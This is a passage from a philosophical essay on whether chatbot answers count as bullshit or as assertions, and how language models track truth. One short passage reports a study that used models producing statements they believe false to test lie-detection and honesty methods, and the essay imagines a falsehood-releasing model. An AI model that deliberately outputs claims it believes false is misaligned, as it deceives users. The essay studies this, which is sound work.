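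At a minimum, the check would have to pass true drafts at a different rate from false ones. If 60 of 100 drafts are true, a check that passes 90 per cent of them regardless of truth releases 54 true answers and 36 false ones, so the share of true answers stays at 60 per cent. If it instead passes 90 per cent of the true drafts and 30 per cent of the false ones, it releases 54 true answers and 12 false ones, and the share rises to about 82 per cent. An outdated atlas would meet this requirement on most questions, but the brochure would on hardly any. Fisher does not state this condition, but her phrase about information that would confirm or refute the content suggests that she should accept it.

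### A model that releases only falsehoods

In another footnote, Fisher imagines a model that assesses its outputs and releases only those it judges to be false. She thinks this might be something like lying but says it would not be bullshitting. The minimal requirement gives the same result. If the check passes three in ten of the 60 true drafts and nine in ten of the 40 false ones, it releases 18 true answers and 36 false ones. The two rates differ as much as before, but now false drafts pass more often than true ones.

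This matches Frankfurt's contrast between liars and bullshitters. In a passage reproduced on Language Log, he says the bullshitter intends neither to report the truth nor to conceal it. The falsehood filter does conceal the truth, or comes as close to concealing it as a mindless system can.

Fisher finds it hard to think of a use for such a system, but researchers at Anthropic have since found one for something similar. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to make models honest and to detect their lies, using models that generate statements they believe to be false. The methods that worked best were prompting the models to be honest and training them further on general anti-deception data. These models differ from Fisher's in that falsehood is measured against the model's own beliefs rather than a separate check.

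The case shows that being free of mindless bullshitting means little by itself. Someone who wants to know the capital of France is better off with the bare loop, which will almost certainly produce "Paris", than with a filter that holds back "Paris" and releases "Lyon". Fisher wants less bullshitting so that people have better information, and that also requires the system to favour the answers it judges to be true. This is closer to what *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) calls honesty, which it separates from accuracy. The benchmark treats the answers a model gives consistently across related questions as the model's beliefs, and uses them to measure lying. The model that relied on an old page and replied "Bonn" could be honest in this sense and still wrong.

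### Prompts that mix fact and fiction

Fisher's definition classifies whole prompts as fact-seeking or not, but many requests are only partly factual. A user might ask for a comic story in which John Major falls into a pond in 1992, and add that the names of his ministers must be correct. If the whole prompt counts as fact-seeking, the model is bullshitting when it invents the fall, even though the user asked for it. If the prompt does not count as fact-seeking, the model can make up the chancellor's name without bullshitting.

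The obvious fix is to apply the definition to each proposition and ask whether the user wants reliable information about it. The model would then need to assess the ministers' names but not the fall. This barely changes the theory, but it makes one of Fisher's remedies harder to build, because a system that sorted prompts at the start would also have to sort the claims within its reply.

The repair does not cover everything people hope to learn from fiction. The Cardiff University blog post *Truth fiction and LLMs* considers the view that novelists help readers understand some truth through observation and reflection, and notes that a novel generated entirely by a language model has no reflective observer writing it. Readers may well want that kind of truth, but it need not appear in any one sentence of the novel. There may therefore be no proposition for a system to check, and Fisher's definition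 does not cover it.

Even the pond prompt is hard to classify. It reads like a question about the public record, but Fisher knew of no such fall and was presumably testing ChatGPT. If a prompt is fact-seeking only when its sender wants the information, it is doubtful that hers was, though the same words typed by a pupil for homework clearly would be. Fisher could instead go by what people who use such words ordinarily want, which is also easier for a system to judge than a particular sender's purpose. A novelist who typed the question hoping for a funny invention, and got one, would then be getting bullshit by her definition.

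## Whether a model's answer is an assertion

Fisher's charge does not depend on whether a model asserts its answers, but other positions in the debate do. If Hicks, Humphries and Slater's definition covers only assertions, as Wyatt suggests, a model that cannot assert produces neither soft nor hard bullshit. A person who asserts something is also held to standards that don't apply to a parrot squawking the same words. When a friend asserts that Lyon is the capital of France, her listeners can ask how she knows, and can expect her to take it back if she has no answer.

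Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of France and it replies, without searching, "The capital of France is Paris." Theories differ on whether the model, the company behind it, a fictional character or nobody asserts this.

### Three accounts of assertion

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, sorts theories of assertion by whether they define it through its causes, its effects, the norms that govern it or the commitments that come with it. Paul Grice's theory looks to the causes, and in particular to what the speaker intends. As Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set it out, a teacher who asserts to a pupil that the capital of France is Paris has three intentions:

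1. She intends the pupil to believe it.
2. She intends the pupil to recognise that she intends this.
3. She intends the pupil to believe it partly because of that recognition.

The last intention distinguishes telling from showing. If the teacher had left an atlas open on the pupil's desk, she might have intended him to form the same belief, but she would not have told him anything.

For the chatbot's answer to qualify, the model would need intentions about what the user believes and recognises. Nothing in the bare loop obviously corresponds to such intentions. Williams and Bayne also report that language models' ability to reason about other minds was brittle at best, though the tests they cite are from 2024 or earlier and are weak evidence about the models of 2026. They add that Grice's account may be too demanding for people as well. There is evidence that adults in conversation often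 rely on cruder shortcuts instead of working out what the other person thinks.

Bernard Williams set a related condition in 1973. He thought a speaker can assert something only if she can decide whether to say what she believes, and that a machine makes no such decisions. The models that Wang, Treutlein and colleagues studied generate statements they believe to be false, so they at least behave as if they met this condition. But it is not obvious that a model that produces a falsehood has decided to do so.

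In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) thinks it is too quick to conclude that models make no assertions because they lack intentions. A defender of chatbots can grant that a model intends nothing and call its output "quasi-assertion". Passengers seem to learn of a delay from an airport loudspeaker in the same way whether an employee or a computer produced the announcement. If intentions make no difference to how listeners gain knowledge, then refusing to call the computer's announcement an assertion is only a choice of terminology.

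Almotahari's own argument against chatbot assertion starts from Grice's idea that conversation is a cooperative activity. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to her listener's goal when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Anyone who receives such respect in a joint activity owes respect in return, and is "mooching" if they don't give it. So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them respect. Almotahari holds that users don't owe this to present-day models, and infers that the models lack discursive respect and cannot be cooperative speakers. But in the paradigm case people pass on knowledge by cooperating, and he counts an act as assertion only if the speaker is able to pass on knowledge in that way. On this view, a human liar still asserts because she has the ability but fails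 to use it, while a chatbot doesn't assert because it lacks the ability. Its users might still learn from it that Paris is the capital, much as they learn the time from a reliable clock.

The argument is weakest where it infers what a model is like from what users owe it. An opponent can start instead from what the model is like. Post-trained models do adapt their answers to what the user is trying to find out, so perhaps users owe them some small courtesy after all, or perhaps such a disposition creates no obligation. Almotahari can reply that adapting an answer is not deliberating about it. That may be correct, but whether a model deliberates is hardly easier to settle than whether it has intentions.

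Timothy Williamson's account defines assertion by a norm, "assert only what you know". Rival versions require the speaker to believe or have justification for what she asserts, or require only that it be true. A speaker who breaks the norm has still made an assertion, just as a driver who runs a red light is still driving. So even if the model does not know that Paris is the capital of France, it may have asserted that claim, though improperly.

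The choice of norm affects which answers are improper. If the norm is truth, "Paris" is proper and "Lyon" is improper, however the model arrived at them. If the norm is knowledge, "Paris" is also improper unless the model knows it, and an unassessed answer is unlikely to count as knowledge. Fisher could then restate her complaint as a breach of the norm of assertion, without using the word "bullshit". The model that found an old page and replied "Bonn" breaks the truth and knowledge norms, but perhaps not the justification norm.

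All this assumes that the norm applies to the model. Peter Pagin, whom Williams and Bayne quote, compares assertion to chess, which nobody can play unless the rules are in force. A baby who pushes a knight across the board has made neither a legal nor an illegal move. Philosophers have proposed that a norm applies only to speakers who understand it, or who commit themselves to it, or whom others can punish for breaking it.

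*The Polite Liar* (2025) assumes that a model's answers are assertions without showing that a norm of assertion governs the model. In its example, a model without access to a calendar states, "The meeting is at 3 PM." The paper counts this statement as an assertion that claims knowledge and leads the user to rely on it. It concludes that models trained on human ratings systematically assert things without access to any justification. But the user's reliance does not show that a norm governs the model, since people also rely on stopped clocks, which do not violate norms of assertion.

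Robert Brandom treats assertion as taking on a commitment. Someone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France becomes responsible for defending the claim if others challenge it. She should also be able to give reasons for it, avoid contradicting it, and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported. A chatbot asked why it answered "Paris" will mention that it is the seat of government, and it will often retract an answer when shown good evidence of a mistake. Williams and Bayne judge that advanced chatbots are far from perfect but meet these expectations "to an impressive degree".

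But a commitment also outlasts the conversation in which it was made. If a friend says "Paris" on Monday and "Lyon" on Tuesday, her listeners can hold her to what she said on Monday. A chatbot with no record of Monday's conversation will not recognise the inconsistency, and it is unclear how its earlier answer committed it to anything. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw on Brandom and conclude that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strict as a claim about justification. A waiter who adds up a bill on a calculator has good reason to trust the total because the calculator has been reliable, whether or not anyone has accepted responsibility for that sum. The conclusion is more convincing as a claim about testimony, since the waiter does not take the calculator's word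 for anything.

### Butlin and Viebahn's two requirements

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that something can make assertions only if its outputs have descriptive functions and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function, roughly, if its job is to represent how things are, as a fuel gauge's reading does. Butlin and Viebahn hold that the outputs of a model that has only been pretrained have no descriptive function. Their function may be only to be statistically probable. If so, "Paris" in a base model's continuation of a question has the same function as "Lyon" in its continuation of a fairy tale. But some developers fine-tune models for correctness, or for groundedness, which means that a source supports what the model states. These models may acquire the function of producing true or informative sentences and so meet the function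 requirement.

Williams and Bayne add that people use chatbots as they do only because the answers are informative often enough, and that this partly explains why chatbots continue to exist. By this reasoning, a product could have a descriptive function even if its developers had never tuned it specifically for correctness.

A model can have a descriptive function without anything assessing its answers, so Fisher's charge could still hold for one that meets this requirement.

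Butlin and Viebahn base the sanction requirement on the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms. On their view, the norms are in force only for speakers whom others can penalise for breaking them, and the penalty is a loss of credibility. Williams and Bayne, who discuss the argument at length, list three conditions that a speaker must meet:

- **Tracking.** The people who deal with the speaker keep track of how credible it is.
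- **Sensitivity.** The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- **Harm.** Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the tracking condition, because people can record how often a chatbot is right and how consistent it is. Some may meet the sensitivity condition, because human judgements of credibility shape a model's dispositions during post-training. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that even advanced chatbots fail the harm condition.

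Butlin and Viebahn give the example of a thermometer with a feedback button, which cleans and recalibrates itself after people have pressed the button enough times to report wrong readings. It meets the tracking and sensitivity conditions, yet it seems absurd to say that it makes assertions or that anyone could sanction it, because it has no interest in being credible. Butlin and Viebahn do not offer a full account of interests, but they suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that the chatbots available when their paper was accepted, in April 2024, do either. Better performance since then does not undermine the argument, because a system can answer more questions correctly without acquiring any interests.

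The thermometer example gives only limited support to the claim that assertion requires interests, because the thermometer lacks relevant abilities as well as interests. It cannot explain or defend a reading, switch from reporting to joking, or understand what its numbers mean. Williams and Bayne think that the intuition that it cannot assert begins to weaken if we imagine it with such abilities. If so, the example does not show that the thermometer fails to assert because it lacks interests.

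Butlin and Viebahn could reply that a sanction must leave its target worse off. Otherwise it is only an adjustment, like recalibrating the thermometer, and a practice that relies on sanctions cannot include something that cannot be sanctioned. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why assertion should require penalties and not just correction. Presumably penalties matter because they make speakers careful. If retraining made a chatbot as careful as concern for reputation makes a person, its users would already have the benefit that sanctions are meant to provide.

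Human examples also cannot show whether assertion requires a speaker with interests, because every human speaker has them. A dying witness can still assert who attacked her, although her reputation will soon be of no use to her. But Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she is the kind of being others can sanction, and that she certainly has an interest in being believed. Williams and Bayne point to toddlers, for whom they think losing credibility is not bad in any robust sense. But a toddler whose parents stop believing her about stomach aches is clearly worse off.

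A better reason to doubt that users can sanction a chatbot is that their distrust usually changes nothing in the model. Butlin and Viebahn require that the sanction come from the agents the system interacts with. A user who catches the wrong answer "Lyon" may trust the chatbot less, but at most the developer may use her rating to train a later model. *How to Count AIs*, a legal analysis, adds that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances based on multiple models. If a thousand copies are answering questions at once and one replies "Lyon", it is unclear whether the copy, the model or its successor has lost credibility. The product's name can carry a reputation across all of them, but it is the company that suffers when that name loses credibility.

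### Assertion by proxy

Perhaps the company makes the assertion. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to Nickel (2013), who compares artificial speech to an errand. A father sends his young daughter to the shop for flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father makes the request and is responsible for it. Likewise, a chatbot's answer would be a proxy assertion, which a person or company makes through the chatbot's words. Nickel allows that sometimes nobody is responsible.

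The father knew what his daughter would ask for, but no one at the company considered whether to tell this user that the capital of France is Paris. Williams and Bayne report that Freiman (2024) makes this objection about chatbots in general. A station's "Please mind the gap" has a human speaker because someone recorded it, but an algorithm generates a chatbot's answers with no direct human involvement.

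The proxy account is more plausible when an organisation endorses all of a system's outputs in advance. Green and Michel (2022) describe an AI system that issues traffic fines for a police department. The department stands behind every fine the system issues, so it is natural to say that the department fined the driver. A company can stand behind its customer service chatbot's answers in the same way, but this is much less plausible for a general-purpose chatbot whose maker warns users that it can make mistakes.

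Users can also assert by proxy. By filing a brief prepared with ChatGPT in 2023, a lawyer asserted that the cases in it existed. Butlin and Viebahn, who deny that the models themselves assert, accept that people can use them to make proxy assertions. But a user who asks a chatbot for the capital of France is seeking information, not asserting anything through it.

Butlin and Viebahn also raise a problem for using the proxy account to explain why chatbots seem to be speakers. Some proxies just read out a script, and so only pass on someone else's assertion. Others, such as a spokeswoman who answers questions on a minister's behalf, have to interpret what the minister thinks. The spokeswoman makes her own assertions about the minister's views, and others can sanction her if those assertions are unwarranted. If a chatbot is like the script reader, it is no more a speaker than a talking clock,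 which Arora (2024) accepts also makes proxy assertions. If it is like the spokeswoman, it needs all the mental capacities that made chatbot assertion doubtful to begin with.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that the rights and duties in a conversation always hold between the particular people speaking. A user who wants to challenge the answer "Paris" will challenge the chatbot, and the company that owns it will not respond because it knows nothing of the exchange. Shifting responsibility to the owner may therefore provide someone to blame for a bad answer, but no one the user can hold to it.

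### Make-believe and role play

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023), like *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, holds that a chatbot's output has no literal meaning. Mallory cites chatbots' lack of intentions and also appeals to conventions, which on one view a speaker follows only if it could do otherwise. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory explains this by treating the exchange as a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a fictional character who gives an answer.

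He bases his account on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. In a child's game, a doll is a prop that players are supposed to imagine is a baby. The doll has no intentions, and players can use an object as a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose, as when an actor uses a banana as a dagger to stab Caesar. Some games are used to convey facts about the real world. For example, someone who is told that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot to work out where the town is. In the same way, the user imagines that a character has told her that the capital of France is Paris, and then comes to believe this about the real France. She gains knowledge if the program that generates the character is reliable enough.

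This lets critics of meaning explain how a user who reads "Lyon" comes away with a false belief. Mallory also thinks it is fairer to users than the usual alternative. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that played a psychotherapist by turning patients' statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory points out that if she had really believed the program was an intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. He compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

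Someone who argues with a bot on Twitter in the belief that it is human is deluded, and Mallory admits that such a person is not engaged in make-believe. But a reader can also be neither deluded nor engaged in make-believe. A traveller who reads "Platform 4" on a departures board takes the words in their ordinary sense without believing or imagining that the board is talking to her. Many people may read "The capital of France is Paris" on a screen the same way. Mallory would presumably extend his account to the board, since he extends it to pocket calculators, but then "make-believe" is too broad to describe anything specific to chatbots.

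Mallory sees no deep difference between a calculator and a chatbot; the chatbot is just a more convincing prop. Williams and Bayne object that a language model is closer than a calculator to having human-like linguistic agency, in substance as well as in appearance. Their objection will not persuade someone who doubts that models have any such agency, but it shows that fictionalism depends on that doubt and so cannot support it.

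Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose a view related to Mallory's, in which a chatbot plays the role of a character. The model produces lines that fit a part, such as that of a helpful assistant, whereas in Mallory's account the user does the pretending. People can then describe the character as knowing or believing things without claiming that there is a mind behind it.

If a model answers "Paris" as a line in a part it is playing, the answer may not be an assertion by the model. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) groups acting a part with quoting and reciting, in which speakers do not present the content as their own claim. Yet a speaker can sometimes assert something while playing a part. A museum guide dressed as a Tudor cook may stay in character and still tell visitors, truthfully and on her own authority, how the kitchen baked its bread. She is asserting this because she offers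 it as fact and knows that the visitors will take it that way. A chatbot's answer to a factual question is more like the guide's statement than an actor's line in *Hamlet*, because users rely on it.

The guide also has beliefs of her own when she takes off the costume, and it is unclear whether a language model has anything comparable apart from the roles it plays. Describing a model's answers as role play can therefore restate the dispute about assertion, but it does not resolve it. A chatbot that writes a bedtime story about Lyon and then answers a question about France has done two different things, and calling both role play does not explain why only the answer can mislead the user about geography.

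### Between asserting and not asserting

This difference between modes is one of Williams and Bayne's reasons for taking seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots also ask questions, give warnings, quote and pretend, and engineers who complain of hallucinations presuppose that only some outputs present things as facts. The other reasons are that chatbots have informative functions and that they explain and defend what they have said. Williams and Bayne weigh these reasons against the objections that chatbots may lack understanding, the right attitudes, a grasp of other minds and the right relation to norms.

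Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler may answer "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" after a day out. She seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo, but it is doubtful that she fully understands the word, has the intentions Grice describes or is answerable for what she says. Williams and Bayne think she is learning to assert, much as a child taking a few unsteady steps is learning to walk. They think chatbots also fall somewhere between asserting and not asserting, though with a different mix of strengths. For instance, a chatbot may understand the norms of assertion better than a toddler does.

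Williams and Bayne answer each objection by arguing that models partly have the ability they are said to lack. Blind people can partly grasp the concept of red through its connections with other concepts, so a model trained only on text might too. They cite evidence of belief-like states, and also work by Todd and colleagues (2023), who found internal states that represent tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers could make a model start or stop performing a task by intervening on the state that represents it. Williams and Bayne suggest that these states may function partly as intentions. Even so, an intention to name the capital of France would not be enough for Grice, because someone who recites capitals to test a microphone has that intention without telling anyone anything.

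Some philosophers reject the idea of partial assertion. Green and Michel say it is hard to make clear sense of something being a speech act to some degree. The walking comparison does not fully answer them, because an ability can come in degrees even when individual uses of it do not. A toddler who manages two wobbly steps can barely walk, but she has taken two steps. So one might accept that the ability to assert develops gradually and still ask whether "Zoo!", or "The capital of France is Paris", was an assertion.

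Williams and Bayne's strongest argument is that any sharp boundary in a child's development would look arbitrary. People assess toddlers' statements against the norms of assertion, and correct them, before the toddlers are fully answerable to those norms. The view also implies, though Williams and Bayne say so only cautiously, that users could treat chatbots the same way without first settling whether chatbots assert. But it gives users no reason to rely on any particular answer, since proto-assertions can be made as carelessly as full assertions.

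### Cappelen and Dever's defence of full speech acts

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the compromise. They hold that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, a position that *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes and criticises. In their view, ChatGPT knows and believes things, has desires, and uses language to express these states, so its answer "The capital of France is Paris" is an assertion in the ordinary sense.

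Cappelen and Dever begin with simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and ask what else must be true of something that does this. They do not start from a theory of assertion and check whether a model meets its conditions. Much of their early argument answers objections to this starting point. One objection relies on the "just an X" fallacy, that of inferring "ChatGPT is just a text predictor" from "ChatGPT predicts text", which is close to the Redescription Fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe.

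A more careful sceptic might claim that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model does those things, and if it excludes them, she has assumed what she set out to prove. A sceptic can avoid this dilemma by saying that text prediction explains the behaviour that leads people to describe ChatGPT as understanding them, while leaving open whether that description is correct. As Cappelen and Dever point out, nobody has yet given such an explanation in full, but its absence does not establish that the model understands.

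They also warn against inferring from a model's mistakes that it has no mind. Children make things up, contradict themselves and refuse to defend what they say, yet nobody concludes that they lack beliefs. Similarly, the answer "Lyon" does not show that a model cannot assert, although the comparison with children does not support the claim that it can.

The argument depends mostly on its starting observations, which the other side disputes. Mallory can agree that people say "ChatGPT understood my question", but count the remark as a report from inside a game of make-believe. Agreement about how users talk will therefore not settle whether such remarks are literal or pretence, though Cappelen and Dever devote part of their book to arguing against pretence.

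Their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible*, reaches a similar result by a different route. It proposes that philosophers abstract from the human features of existing theories to reach a notion of assertion, or of saying, that fits machines. Williams and Bayne think this is unlikely to succeed, because someone would have to develop the revised theory and then show that it is better than existing theories by some agreed standard. They are right to ask for that comparison, because it is easy to find a notion of assertion that covers chatbots, and several notions already cover an airport loudspeaker. The important question is whether an assertion in the revised sense would still entitle the user to what she gets from a human speaker, such as someone who answers for the claim.

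Cappelen and Dever argue in a later chapter that ChatGPT has beliefs and aims at truth. If they are right, Fisher's position becomes much harder to defend, because the model's answer "Paris" would then come from its beliefs, just as the geography teacher's answer from memory comes from the teacher's beliefs.

### How people treat chatbot statements

Several of these accounts make claims about users that experiments could test. Mallory's account requires users to imagine a speaker, and Butlin and Viebahn's requires them to keep track of a chatbot's credibility. There is still little direct evidence on whether people hold chatbots to the norms of assertion.

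PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a study by Esther Boissin of Cornell University, with 955 participants drawn from a group of more than 8,000. An AI gave the participants counterarguments to conspiracy theories and was labeled as either an AI or a human expert. The conversations reduced belief in the conspiracies, and the label made no difference. Boissin concludes that in this setting people respond to the content rather than to who delivers it.

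The study measured persuasion, so it does not show that people treat a chatbot's statements as they treat a person's assertions. An argument can persuade through its reasons, which readers can weigh for themselves whatever the source. "The capital of France is Paris" gives no reasons, so a user who does not already know the answer has to trust the source. The label might therefore have a much larger effect in a study of bare factual answers.

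HERA's *NIHAI* describes a European research project on what people expect from conversations with AI. Its leader, Markus Kneer of the University of Graz, is among the philosophers Almotahari lists as holding that chatbots assert. In a 2025 study, Kneer and Viehoff asked participants about difficult moral trade-offs between fairness and total benefit. Participants preferred fairness, at some cost in benefit, more often when an AI system had to decide than when a human did. In a preprint, Kneer, Loi and Christen compared trust in an AI with trust in a human expert of equal ability, and found that how well people calibrated their trust varied greatly between domains. These results don't address assertion, and the project's studies comparing the norms of assertion for chatbots and for human speakers are still in preparation.

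A useful experiment would give people the same unchecked answer from a chatbot and from a librarian, make it true in some versions and false in others, and ask whether each of them should have given it. If people blamed the librarian but not the chatbot for an answer that was true only by luck, they would be holding the librarian to a norm of knowledge and the chatbot at most to a norm of truth. If they blamed both equally, that would show only that people apply the norm of knowledge to chatbots, not that a chatbot does wrong when it violates the norm.

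### What each account means for Fisher's claim

Fisher's claim is compatible with most accounts of who makes the assertion. It would be in doubt only if the output had no literal content, or if the model had beliefs or functions that might count as assessment. The table applies each account to "The capital of France is Paris", produced by a general-purpose chatbot without a search.

| Account | Who asserts it, if anyone | Whether Fisher's claim survives |
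|---|---|---|
| Communicative intention (Grice) | Nobody, unless the model has intentions about the user's beliefs | Yes |
| Cooperative speech (Almotahari) | Nobody | Yes |
| Norm of knowledge (Williamson) | The model, if the norm is in force for it | Yes, and the answer may also breach the norm |
| Commitment (Brandom) | The model, if it can take on commitments; otherwise only a person who accepts responsibility | Yes |
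| Function and sanction (Butlin and Viebahn) | Nobody | Yes, unless having the function of giving true answers counts as assessment |
| Proxy assertion (Nickel) | A person or company that stands behind the answer, and often nobody | Yes for the model, though the person may have checked the answer |
| Make-believe (Mallory) | A fictional character, and in reality nobody | Only if she extends "propositional content" to fictional content |
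| Role play (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds) | The character the model plays, and perhaps not the model | Yes |
| Proto-assertion (Williams and Bayne) | The model, in part | Yes, but less securely if belief-like states produce the answer |
| Full speech acts (Cappelen and Dever) | The model | Doubtful, because an answer from belief resembles the teacher's answer from memory |

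## The view that models track truth, and what counts as assessing it

Defenders of language models argue that the bare loop's answers may depend on the facts even if nothing checks them. Similarly, a geography teacher who answers "Paris" from memory is probably right, because what she learned came, directly or indirectly, from the facts about France. Routledge, who denies that chatbots have a bullshitter's motives, compares the model to a compass. The needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find geographic north because magnetic and geographic north roughly agree in most places. In the same way, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. Routledge says that the accuracy of this indirect tracking depends on the training data and fine-tuning, and that calling the model indifferent to truth is misleading.

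Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept the correlation but, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, deny that it gives a chatbot any intention to convey truths. A compass also has no intention of indicating north, yet people don't call it a bullshitter. Hicks et al. judge indifference by the model's aims, while Routledge judges it by what the model's output depends on. The compass comparison is a weaker objection to Fisher's claim, because a compass does not assess whether it is pointing north.

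One reader commented under Routledge's article that the magnetic and geographic poles are in different places, and that a compass becomes more erratic near the geographic one. The difference doesn't matter to a walker in Wales, but it does to a polar explorer, who can't tell from the needle alone how far off it is. This makes the comparison more useful, because probability and truth also agree well on some subjects and badly on others, and users can't tell from the wording of an answer how well they agree.

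### Inherited and live contact with the facts

An answer tracks the truth if it would tend to be different had the facts been different. Suppose Lyon had been the capital of France since 1900. Atlases, newspapers and encyclopedias would have reported it, the training text would have included those reports, and the model would now answer "Lyon". So the model's answer, "Paris", does depend on the facts. But if the French government moved to Lyon next week, the bare loop would still produce "Paris".

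Reynolds (2026) names the two cases in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. An output has derivative answerability if people corrected the texts it derives from against the facts and the effects of their corrections survived training. It has live answerability if a new mismatch with the facts can affect what the system produces now. A bare model's outputs can have only derivative answerability.

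A system has what Reynolds calls corrective control only if it can also detect and repair new errors. It must receive evidence about the facts, have a check that is independent enough of the original answer, be able to work out what went wrong, and improve the answer when it revises it. A model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the code has some of this control, while a model that writes the same program in one go has none, even if the program works.

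Reynolds also gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory might report this from a calibrated instrument's reading, and a model working only from text might produce it because such numbers are common in lab reports. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the laboratory's number would have been higher if the sample had contained more lead.

Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" in a modest sense, to mean patterned support that makes a system get things right. The philosopher Robert Nozick used it for a stricter condition on knowledge, about what a person would believe if the facts were different. The modest sense implies that search should help most when a model lacks access to a record, and that comparing several of its answers should help most when the problem is inconsistency. Training on human preferences should improve a model's conversational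 manner before its accuracy. If these additions all helped equally with every task, that would count against Reynolds's distinctions.

### True answers without a grasp of the evidence

A model that immediately answers whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true will say yes without having worked through the proof. This is plausibly because many texts describe the theorem as proved, so pretraining made that answer likely. Post-training may then have increased the influence of texts that resemble reliable sources. If so, the model combines what many people have written, giving some more weight than others, rather than repeating one of them.

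If the user then asks why the theorem is true, the model can write an explanation, but that explanation cannot have caused the answer because it came afterwards. Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to affect it, though it does not always do so. The idea that models draw their answers from training text is partly speculative, and it cannot be complete, because models can also solve simple sums that appear nowhere in that text. But where it holds, the model gives a true answer without having weighed the evidence, as would most people who know that the theorem is true.

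Combining many people's answers can give a more accurate result than most of those people would give alone. Suppose 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. A program that always picks the most probable answer would give the majority's answer, while one that samples in proportion to what people wrote would be wrong about 40 per cent of the time. How well a model tracks truth therefore depends partly on its temperature setting.

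The calculation assumes that the writers do not copy each other. If all 101 took their answer from the same website, the majority would be no more reliable than that website. And if each independent writer had only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Popular myths are an example. *Language Without Propositions* (Mácha, 2026) cites research on large text collections in which the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains is much more common than the correction. Hicks and his co-authors' condition, that people are right more often than chance, therefore has to hold for each subject separately. Where the condition fails, post-training can compensate, but only if someone involved knows that the popular answer is wrong.

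### Whether true answers are part of a chatbot's function

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue from what developers designed the models to do. In his journal article, Routledge replies by also considering what the models are designed to do. He draws on the work of Larry Wright and of Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas to distinguish several philosophical accounts of function, which lead to different conclusions about chatbots.

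Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Williams and Bayne say people keep using chatbots because the answers are often informative. By Wright's test, that probably makes giving true answers one of a chatbot's functions. Sounding agreeable may be another, if it also keeps people coming back, so Wright's account does not make truth a chatbot's only function, or even its main one.

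In a 2010 book, Houkes and Vermaas connect an artefact's function to a plan for using it. Roughly, designers choose an object for something it can do and tell others how to use it for that purpose, and they need good reason to believe it will work. A company that promotes its chatbot for looking up facts, and has tested it for that use, gives it the function of answering correctly. If another company sold the same model as a tool for inventing characters in novels, giving true answers would not be part of its function.

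On either account, a model can malfunction. A product whose function is to inform people has failed when it answers "Lyon", even if every step of the computation ran normally. This is a good reply to the claim that models are indifferent to truth by design, but having a function does not amount to assessing anything.

### Mácha's argument that truth cannot constrain a model

Mácha thinks that current models lack something they would need for truth to guide their answers. He begins with a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said that a neural network contains nothing corresponding to a proposition such as that the capital of France is Paris, only blends of things that often occur together. Mácha's argument goes roughly as follows:

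1. A hallucination is mainly a failure to produce truthful output.
2. To produce only truthful claims, a model must represent truth internally.
3. Propositions are what is true or false, so a model that represents truth must represent propositions.
4. Current models represent meaning at the level of tokens and have no proper internal representation of propositions.
5. So truth and falsity cannot constrain what the models generate in the way that factual discourse requires.

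Mácha has a demanding notion of a proposition. It would be a separate unit inside the model, with a truth value or a probability of being true. Developers could find and change it without affecting other units, and it would be linked to a checkable fact or a trusted database. Mácha calls the lack of such units the truth representation problem. He distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that neither the training text nor the user's prompt reliably marks which claims are true. A model trained only on true sentences could still combine their parts into a false one.

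Mácha's most concrete evidence comes from attempts to correct individual facts. He reports that De Cao and colleagues edited a model that had named "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia so that it correctly answered "Windhoek". The edit also lowered the probability the model gave to "Moscow" as the capital of Russia. If the model had stored each fact separately, correcting one should not have affected the other. The edit also shows a failure of tracking, since the probability of an answer about Russia changed when nothing about Russia had. But the model could still answer "Moscow" despite the lower probability, and people don't normally edit a model's weights between questions.

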